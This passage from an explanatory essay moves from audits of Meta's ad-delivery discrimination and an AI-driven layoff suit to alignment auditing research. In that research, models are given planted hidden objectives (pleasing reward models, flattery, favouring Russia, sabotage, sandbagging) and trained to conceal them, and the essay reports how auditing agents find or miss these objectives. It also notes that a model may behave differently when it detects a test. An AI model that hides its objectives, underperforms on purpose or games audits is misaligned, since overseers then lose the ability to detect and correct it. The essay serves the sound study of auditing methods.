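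Meta acknowledged, in a passage of the decision that Dotto quotes, that a user's gender can be part of the algorithm, and it did not dispute that this could promote stereotyping. In an October 2026 interview for Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a jurist at Bureau Clara Wichmann, said that Meta accepted at the hearing that it uses data such as age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which ad. Bannor also said that platforms justify this by pointing to advertisers' wish to reach people who are likely to click.

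The admission is evidence about a signal (the third level of claim), and the nine ads alone could not have supplied it. But "can be part of the algorithm" is not enough to determine how much gender affected the mechanic ad, or whether the ad's audience would have changed if Meta had removed gender as a signal. The remark about clicks fits an engagement objective, but it is an opponent's summary of what platforms in general argue.

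The institute found no discrimination by age, although the complainants' data showed that some ads reached certain age groups more than others. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The decision is not legally binding, but experts told Dotto that a court would have to consider it if the case went further.

### Complaints in France and the United States

The French equality watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 after a complaint that also involved Global Witness. It found that Facebook's system treats users differently by gender and that this amounts to indirect sex discrimination. It recommended changes and gave Meta three months to report on them, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

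Real Women in Trucking (2022), an association of women truck drivers in the United States, made a comparable accusation. It asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, to investigate what it called systemic gender and age discrimination in job advertising on Facebook. Filing such a charge starts an investigation but is not evidence that the accusation is true.

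### How the law acts on an unexplained disparity

The European bodies could rule against Meta without knowing its objective because indirect discrimination law splits the burden of proof. The complainant first presents facts from which one can presume that a practice disadvantages a group. The company must then disprove this or justify the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim that the company could not reasonably achieve in a less harmful way. US disparate impact law is similar in employment cases. The employer must defend the practice as a business necessity, and the worker can respond by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

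This puts the burden on the side that has the data, but it also means that a company can lose by failing to explain itself. For example, optimiser A might maximise clicks and optimiser B might buy the cheapest impressions, yet both might show a job ad to 600 men and 400 women. If neither operator justified the disparity, a tribunal could reach the same finding against both, and readers could not tell from the decisions which optimiser maximised clicks.

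A company that does answer has to name an aim, which can be useful evidence, but it has an incentive to pick the most respectable aim that fits the facts. "We show people jobs that interest them" sounds better than "we show people whatever earns us the most", and either aim may produce the same audience. An investigator would want to compare the answer with internal documents written before the dispute.

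### Inferring why Meta dismissed 26 employees

A 2026 lawsuit raises the same problem outside advertising: how to infer a selection rule from the people it selected. Twenty-six Meta employees allege that the company used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off, and that it targeted them because they have disabilities or took medical or family leave.

In July, Judge William Orrick declined to stop Meta from completing the dismissals. Reuters' *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* (2026) quotes him as saying that the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened". He did not decide whether their allegations are true.

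The 26 cases cannot establish even a disparity by themselves, because people who believe they lost their jobs over medical leave are more likely to join a lawsuit about it. The first step is to compare Meta's dismissal rates for people who had taken leave and people who hadn't. If Meta dismissed 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, that would be a disparity, but several rules could explain it. A tool might penalise leave directly, or it might rank people by how much work they completed in the past year. Under the second rule, someone who was away for four months would fall behind even if the tool had no record of the reason.

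An investigator could separate these rules by looking at people who joined Meta four months into the year. They also had only eight months to complete work, but they took no leave. If Meta dismissed them at the 20% rate too, total output would be the better explanation. If it dismissed them at the 10% rate, leave itself would look more likely, though managers might also have made allowances for new employees. The investigator would still have to show that managers followed the tool's recommendations.

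The employees may never be able to make this comparison in public. They signed agreements to settle disputes by arbitration, which is confidential and bars class actions. Christine Webber, a civil rights lawyer, told Reuters that even a worker who proved that a system discriminates could not share the evidence with colleagues.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain some of the missing data without a lawsuit. It applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook. Since the detailed rules took effect in October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they need the data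 to study a systemic risk. Under the Act, these risks include harm to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

Under the Act, regulators can order a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommendation algorithms. Researchers can request data but have no right to such an explanation, so they would still have to infer the objective themselves.

But they could do so from much better evidence. A researcher studying the Dutch mechanic ad could ask for the predicted click rate and the price of an impression for everyone eligible to see it, including people for whom it lost the auction. If the predictions were equal for men and women but the prices differed, competition would explain the skew. If the prices were equal and the predictions differed, the researcher could check the predictions against what a random sample of users actually did, provided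 Meta had shown the ad to such a sample. The detailed rules give advertising prices as an example of data researchers may request. Meta could object that a request would expose trade secrets, but it would then have to propose another way to provide the data or a suitable substitute.

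## Language models with objectives planted by researchers

Even if Meta released its click predictions and auction prices, no outsider could check a conclusion about its objective against the right answer, so ad auditors don't know how often they are right. Researchers who study language models can find out by planting an objective. In an auditing game, one group trains an objective into a model, and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

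### A model trained to please its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model exploits faults in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. If a reward model scores recipes higher when they include chocolate, a language model can raise its score by adding chocolate, whether or not anyone wants it.

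Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reused this game in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and describe how the objective was planted. The target was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its first stage of training included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

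*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the hidden objective. One failure in four is weak evidence about what an auditor needs, because teams vary in skill and no team can repeat the investigation once it has learned the answer.

The game requires finding the model's objective, which is harder than spotting odd behaviour. Someone who notices unwanted chocolate and missing advice about doctors has found two habits, but not what connects them. A model with 47 unrelated habits would look the same on all 47 topics as a model that pursues high reward-model scores. Testing the five preferences that the second stage left out could distinguish the two. Only the model that pursues high scores would be expected to show those five, because its first-stage training described all 52. Like the sports-car ad, this test would occur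 only to someone who already suspected the right objective.

### Replaying the game with AI agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the game to AI agents, which start each run with no memory of the last and therefore avoid the problem of players who already know the answer. The agents could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. The researchers warn that the results may be unrepresentative because they had also used this game to develop the agents.

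Interpretability tools and a search of the training data mattered most in these runs, and an outside auditor of a commercial model would normally have access to neither. One interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the earlier agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the data used to make the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search for text that revealed the planted objective.

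### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

A method that works on one planted objective may fail on another. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours include flattering every user, agreeing with users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations on AI safety.

The researchers trained each of the 14 behaviours into the model in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. The resulting models often admitted the behaviour, so the researchers trained them further not to admit it, using one of two methods. This gave 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, training data and concealment method. Before the concealment training, the models trained on documents admitted the behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts,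 and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%. The more effective concealment method reduced these figures to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (about 19,000 words), then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. For each of 13 sets of tools, the researchers repeated this 16 times on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs per set.

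In every run, the agent could hold ordinary conversations and write the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Most tool sets included one additional tool.

| Added tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The target continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The target writes the user's next message instead of a reply | 53.2% |
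| Prefilling, with a helper | The auditor supplies the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads reports from another auditing program's conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts and runs them all. Without it, the three sampling tools achieved only 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary conversation, partly because agents barely used them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

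### Prompts and replies against internal activity

Tools that used only prompts and replies did better overall than tools that read or changed the model's internal activity. The five internal tools helped on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with them than with conversation alone.

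This result depends heavily on how the researchers made the target models. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on thousands of documents about their own behaviour. Asking such a model to continue a document is a natural way to recover some of that content. When researchers planted the behaviour through conversations and used the stronger concealment method, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

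Sheshadri and colleagues call the winning tools black-box because they work without access to the model's internals. But an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot often can't make it continue raw text, write the user's messages or start its reply with chosen words. By the stricter standard of the ad audits, the relevant figure is closer to the 35.5% for ordinary conversation.

The scoring is also lenient. Every target had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right. In an audit of a real company, each wrong guess would be a false accusation. An ad auditor with ten guesses could list clicks, viewing time, purchases, revenue and six other candidates, and would have a good chance of including the real objective without having learned anything from the data.

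AuditBench also mostly tests whether an agent can identify a behaviour, which is easier to find than an objective. For example, a commercial model might flatter its users because its training rewarded high ratings or long conversations. An agent that answered "flattery" would succeed on AuditBench without determining which of these the training had rewarded.

### Evidence that agents misread

Agents sometimes had the evidence they needed and still failed to identify the planted behaviour. One such behaviour makes a model much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri reports described this change directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An ad auditor who sees a skewed audience and concludes that the platform maximises clicks may be making the same kind of mistake, but has no known answer to check that conclusion against.

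Other tools produced false leads. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating those supposed faults. A model's confession is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor can also get the model to show the behaviour.

When a tool helped, it was usually because its output gave the agent topics to ask about. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs on the easiest version. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose output included patterns related to AI governance. It succeeded in 15 when it used prefilling with a helper instead, so reading internal activity was useful but not necessary.

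### Audits since AuditBench

The best results on AuditBench since then come from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which outperformed every earlier method, whether based on prompts or on internal activity. It trains a small add-on to make a model report its own hidden behaviours. The method got at least some correct reports from 50 of the 56 models, though a model counts among the 50 even if most of its reports are wrong. Customers of a commercial chatbot cannot use the method because they cannot attach the add-on to the model.

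*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) succeeded on all seven of the AuditBench models it tested, which were smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. It started with 13 models but dropped the six that didn't clearly show the planted behaviour. To be kept, a model had to show the behaviour in over half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. A planted objective therefore gives researchers a known answer only if the planting worked, and an auditor who doesn't find a behaviour that the model rarely shows may not have made a mistake.

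Other studies disagree about whether auditors need internal access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team had to work out which models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough. A deliberate failure can look just like an unintended one, so one would expect the models' replies to be uninformative here. The game had only ten models and one team of auditors, so it can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

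*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) found, in contrast, that access to internal activity did not improve the audit of 108 models. Other people's tampered training data had supposedly biased each model on one task. However, the study's black-box auditor was well equipped. It could see the probability of each next word, compare the model with the version from before the tampering, and choose from a list of 141 candidate tasks.

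The success of black-box audits may also depend on whether a model's written reasoning reveals its bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and asked an AI agent to recover them. The agent succeeded much more often on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). An ad auction produces no written reasoning, so ad auditors have no comparable source of evidence.

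### Translating internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the model that pleases reward models again, but gave some agents no access to its training data. These agents instead had a natural language autoencoder, which translates the model's internal activity into ordinary text.

As a model processes each word, it produces a long list of numbers. The autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. One copy turns the list into a short description, and the other rebuilds the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description must carry information about them, but training does not reward the description for being true.

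In a typical successful run, an agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as putting chocolate in a recipe. It then applied the tool to the reply and found descriptions of the habit as a known bias of reward models. With this tool, agents could find the root cause without any training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't help. The new tool did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit to the objective behind it, which is the hardest step in an ad audit.

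Agents that could search only the first-stage training data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents assumed that the fault came from later training, so those with the later data spent most of their time searching it. Those with only the first-stage data found the invented Oxford documents almost immediately.

The descriptions can also be wrong. They tend to be right about a text's theme but include false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. The results also depend on which layer, or stage of the model's processing, the tools are trained on. Tools trained on a later layer produced descriptions that covered individual habits but not reward models, so an auditor using only those tools could have listed many habits without finding the objective.

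*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives Anthropic's assessment from December 2026 that tools for translating internal activity into text are proving workable but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools. Lindsey also expects auditors who read only outputs to miss more as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

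### How much more these auditors could see

Even the agent with ordinary conversation alone had far more to work with than someone who buys ads.

| Auditor | What the auditor can choose | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ad buyer | Its own ad, audience, budget and goal | Totals by gender, age or region |
| Chatbot user | The whole prompt and every follow-up | The whole reply |
| User of special sampling tools | Also the reply's first words or the format | The whole reply |
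| Auditor with the model's weights | Also changes to internal activity | Replies and internal activity |
| Developer | Also the training itself | All of this and the training data |

An ad buyer can't easily make up for missing access by collecting more data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats access, data and compute as resources that an auditor can trade against each other. In one of its case studies, the auditor tries to tell whether a model's reply is a lie. The auditor could start with the reply's text, add the probability of each word, then add the model's internal activity, with 100 to 3,000 queries per model. An ad buyer who runs 3,000 campaigns instead of 100 gets more precise totals, but still doesn't see the prediction or price for any person.

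Follow-up questions matter even more. When an AuditBench agent suspected that a model disliked AI regulation, it could ask about a particular law, then about a law in another field, and compare the answers within minutes. An ad auditor with a similar suspicion has to design and pay for another pair of ads, then wait for a result that may again be two percentages.

The language-model auditors also had the advantage of knowing that there was probably something to find. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditors knew to look for a preference but not what it was for, and they succeeded only if they named it exactly, for example as a preference for owls. Nobody told Global Witness whether Facebook's auction had a hidden preference.

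### Would these behaviours show up as group disparities?

None of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench depends directly on a user's gender, race or age, so an auditor who had only group totals could miss many of them. The auditor could collect those totals by sending requests that are identical except for the user's apparent group, as in hiring tests of commercial models, or by counting what happens in ordinary use, where groups may ask about different things.

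| Planted behaviour | Identical requests | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering every user | No gap | No gap |
| Giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | No gap | A tiny gap, if more of them belong to one group |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | No gap | A gap, if one group is wrong more often |
| Favouring Russia in policy discussions | No gap | A gap, if one group discusses policy more |

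The table assumes that the model doesn't also react to the group itself.

Flattery is the simplest case. If the model flatters all men and all women, the totals for the two groups are equal, and comparing them will not reveal the behaviour, however much data there is. But someone who reads a handful of replies will probably notice it, and the AuditBench agent found it reliably through ordinary conversation.

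The model that favours Anthropic researchers does treat two groups of people differently, but not demographic groups. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the men who use it is an Anthropic researcher, and one in 2,000 of the women. These users always get purely positive feedback, and everyone else gets it 20% of the time. The overall rates are then:

- Men: 0.1% × 100% + 99.9% × 20% = 20.08%
- Women: 0.05% × 100% + 99.95% × 20% = 20.04%

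The auditor would need nearly eight million replies per gender for a gap this small to pass the usual test of significance. Even then, the result would wrongly suggest a very slight bias towards men.

With the user-sampling tool and its helper, the AuditBench agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model was trained on conversations or documents involving Anthropic researchers, so when the tool made it write the user's message, it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. This comparison works like paired ads, except that the agent had first found out what to vary.

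A model that agrees with users who are wrong can produce a large gap between groups. Suppose 40% of older users and 20% of younger users say that antibiotics cure colds. If the model agrees with them and answers everyone else correctly, it will give wrong answers to 40% of older users and 20% of younger ones. An auditor might conclude that the model is worse at questions about older people's health or gives less careful answers to older users. To find the real cause, the auditor would have to keep the user's age the same and change what the user says about antibiotics.

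The model that favours Russia might also produce a gap, if men discuss foreign policy with it more often than women do. But a model that favoured any other country could produce the same gap. An auditor could tell from the totals which group received more slanted replies, but would have to read the replies to learn which country they favoured.

The objective of scoring well with reward models would affect the model's answers on many topics. Older users might miss more recommendations to see a doctor because they ask more medical questions, while people who cook would get more chocolate in their recipes. An auditor comparing group totals might find both disparities and have no reason to connect them.

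### From planted objectives to unintended ones

Developers mostly worry about objectives that nobody planted, and auditors may find those harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity. An objective that develops gradually throughout training may not cause such a small, readable change.

Some methods also need an earlier version of the model for comparison. *Localize-and-Detect* uses the version from before the tampering. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons before and after extra training, and reports that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. If an unwanted objective developed during ordinary training, there may be no earlier version that is both free of the objective and capable enough to compare.

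Planting an objective can also give the model words for it. The model that pleases reward models had learned from documents that named and described its biases, which may be why a tool could find "reward model biases" in its internal activity. A model that picked up the same tendency by trial and error might have no such label for it.

There is some evidence that the tools also work on unintended behaviour. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts written in English. Text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extracted from the model's internal activity suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to faulty training data that confirmed the explanation, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. But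 the fault was conspicuous and had a simple cause, and the investigators worked for the developer.

Most of these games also do not measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an AI agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and cleared two harmless ones. Random guessing would get all five right only about 3% of the time, but an auditor who was right about each model 70% of the time would do so about 17% of the time. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs in concealment.

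AI auditors complicate these tests further because they may pass by inspecting the test instead of the model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) plants flaws in models that predict medical outcomes and lets GPT-6 Astra only submit data and do calculations on the answers. The researchers removed from error messages any details that might have revealed the flaws. They also recorded every call the auditor made and read those in which it tried to look inside the tool.

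A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so behaving well during an audit does not prove that it will behave well in use.

The variation within AuditBench is perhaps the best reason to be cautious about any single success rate. With the same 14 behaviours and the same auditor, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the kind of training that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the rate for an objective that arises by accident, or whether that rate lies between them.

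## Group disparities in deployed language models

The auditors in AuditBench could check their guesses against a list of planted behaviours. No such list exists for a commercial model, so auditors often start the way ad auditors do, by comparing how the model treats different groups of people. Many of these audits concern hiring.

### Changing only the name on a résumé

Economists measure hiring discrimination by sending employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. One name is much more common among Black Americans and the other among white Americans. If employers call back more of the applicants with distinctively white names, the names must be the reason.

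Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, four for each of 6,006 real job postings.

Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that economists found in a large field experiment with human employers. None of the newer models significantly favoured white names.

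| Model | Released | Gap in interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant |

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the other twelve models favoured women by up to 5.8 points.

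This method supports the third level of claim more easily than an ad audit does. The researchers sent both résumés directly to the model, with no advertiser or rival bidder involved, so the gap came from the model's response to the name. It is less certain what the model inferred from the name, because a name can suggest social class or age as well as race.

A gap near zero also doesn't mean that a model ignores names. Every newer model gave the two résumés different answers in at least 547 pairs. GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 0.14 points amounts to only about 34 pairs, so most of its split decisions cancelled out. Some of those splits may be random, because a model can answer the same request differently each time, and sending each résumé twice would show how many were.

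Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model answers. The evidence for this is weak, because only one model represents 2023 and the researchers could not test the explanation by changing a model's training. In addition, the same developer released the two Llama models four months apart, yet only the smaller one had a significant gap.

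These audits test models rather than the products built on them. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. A product like this may hide names or add its own instructions, so it could remove gaps found in the underlying model or introduce new ones.

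### The same candidates at a named company

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that a model can pass a simple name test and fail a more realistic one. They changed the names on IT workers' real résumés and told the models not to discriminate. In the simple test, the gaps between groups were about two points or less.

The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, although the instructions against discrimination had not changed. Other models and companies produced gaps of up to 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

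Small changes to the task removed the racial gaps or brought them back. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no" with Meta's description in the prompt. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing first. They returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

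The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed an obvious possible cause, all the language about diversity in Meta's description, such as a line about needing "as many different voices as we can get".

Another possible explanation is that the added details change how many candidates are close to the pass mark. Suppose a model scores each résumé out of 100 and adds five points for a Black-sounding name. If the pass mark is 20 and only one résumé in 100 scores between 15 and 20, the bonus changes one decision in 100. If the pass mark is 70 and eleven résumés in 100 score between 65 and 70, the bonus changes eleven. The model's preference is the same in both cases. An auditor could check this by asking the model for scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

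The models' written reasoning did not help explain the gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Each explanation read like an ordinary assessment of the candidate's skills.

Karvonen and Marks learned more by changing the open models' internal activity. They averaged the activity separately for text about Black people and text about white people, and used the difference as a "race direction". They then moved the activity for every résumé to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. After these changes, the gaps usually fell below one point and never exceeded 2.5 points.

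The same edit reduced a gap between résumés that mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, and those that mentioned one at a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. The colleges could also differ in prestige, but an edit built from other signals of race would probably not remove an effect of prestige. The result is strong evidence for a third-level claim, that the disparity arises through the models' internal representation of race. An outside auditor cannot repeat the experiment on a commercial model without access to its weights.

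### Why the direction of a gap is weak evidence

The group gaps in GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B are weak evidence about the models' objectives. An auditor who tested only GPT-3.5-turbo might wrongly infer that language models learn employers' prejudices from text, while one who tested only Llama-3.1-8B might infer, with as little support, that developers train models to favour minorities.

Developers train all of these models in broadly the same way, first to predict text and then to give answers that score well, yet the gaps point in both directions. Mistral Small is a clearer case because its gap was 2 points in one result and 11 in another with identical weights, so any objective it has is compatible with both. The rest of the prompt can change a language model's gap while its objective stays the same, just as rival advertisers' bids can change an ad's audience while the platform's objective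 stays the same.

Different objectives could produce the same gap. A three-point preference for Black names could come from a model that predicts what a cautious recruiter would write, one that avoids answers a human rater might call racist, or one that follows the employer's apparent preferences. An auditor could test for the third by telling the model that the employer wants strictly equal treatment and rewards nothing else. Karvonen and Marks's instructions against discrimination are close to this test, and the gaps persisted despite them, which is some evidence against the third objective.

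### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' values directly. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. A model could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

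They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because the models did not always give the same answer, the researchers assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), following a normal distribution. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

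where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. The fitting program works backwards from the observed choices to the averages and variances.

To compare lives in different countries, the researchers used outcomes with different numbers of people and fitted a curve for each country:

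utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, and one Japanese life has a utility 1.15 higher than one American life. Then N American lives equal one Japanese life when 0.5 × ln(N) = 1.15, which gives N ≈ 10. If a were 1, N would be about 3.2. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a model that responds only weakly to the number of people.

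For GPT-4o, the fitted exchange rate was about 10 American lives for one Japanese life and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

Several findings suggest that these results are more than noise. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Simple programs could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

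These findings show that a utility function summarises the models' choices well. Mazeika and colleagues use them to make the fourth-level claim that models have value systems that guide their actions. But a function can fit the choices without having produced them, as with the rewards in inverse reinforcement learning.

The question is also ambiguous, because a model asked which state of the world it prefers may not be deciding whom to save. News that 100 patients in a poor country survived a disease might be evidence that the country's hospitals are improving, and a model could prefer that news without valuing those patients more. An auditor could reduce the ambiguity by stating in each option that the other group dies.

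### A neutral answer to the same question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with different answer options. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries, using either a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way or a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. Its answers again favored lives in some countries over others on the four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" every time on the five-point scale.

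Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found that models often express indifference in a forced choice by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o, for example, chose "A" between $3,000 and a car regardless of which was listed first, but consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers average over both orders, so a model that always picks "A" is scored as exactly indifferent. The forced choice alone would therefore not create a consistent preference for Japan.

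Both results can be true, just as a person who says they have no preference between tea and coffee may still take tea whenever they have to choose. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that decides its answer when it is forced to choose, or it may have learned in training that "No preference" is the proper reply to questions about the value of lives. Neither experiment shows what the model would do if its answer affected real people.

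Khan and colleagues also found that two changes that should not matter, reversing the order of the answers in an opinion survey and asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries' populations.

### Changing the task around the choice

Mazeika and colleagues had run their own robustness checks. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabeled the options and placed the questions after long passages of code. The utilities before and after each change were highly correlated.

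A high correlation across all outcomes can hide large changes in how a model ranks similar ones, because almost any model will rank a cure for a disease above a nuclear war. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) showed this with five models and 50 outcomes. The models made the same choices as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

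Exchange rates changed more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Each rate was the ratio of two utilities, without the logarithmic curve, so this does not tell us how much GPT-4o's figure of 10 would change. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when the setting was a school essay. It did not do so for any region when the setting was a news article, a Reddit post or no task.

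The direction of group preferences also shifted with the task. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models which countries had better "vibes" or more beautiful people. All five moved towards poorer countries when writing a video script and towards richer ones when given no task. Rewording the question had much less effect. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered 37% of the country comparisons, while rewording the question altered 10%.

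Someone who wants to know how a model will treat countries in news articles can test it on news articles. It is harder to infer a single objective that explains the model's behavior in all settings. One such objective might be to write what readers of each kind of text expect, but then the exchange rate between lives would be a by-product rather than the objective itself.

If the fitted utilities were objectives, one would expect a model to work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when such outcomes are at stake and found no effect. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared 8,400 pairs of work samples. The gaps in fitted utility were large, averaging 2.18, so similarity between the outcomes is unlikely to explain the result. However, the models may not have believed that their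 work would affect the outcome, or they may already have been doing their best.

In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium ran a similar exchange-rate test on newer models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. Arctotherium believes this was deliberate, but equal exchange rates are not enough to support a claim about intent. Documents from the model's developer, xAI, would be better evidence.

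### Chatbots with something to sell

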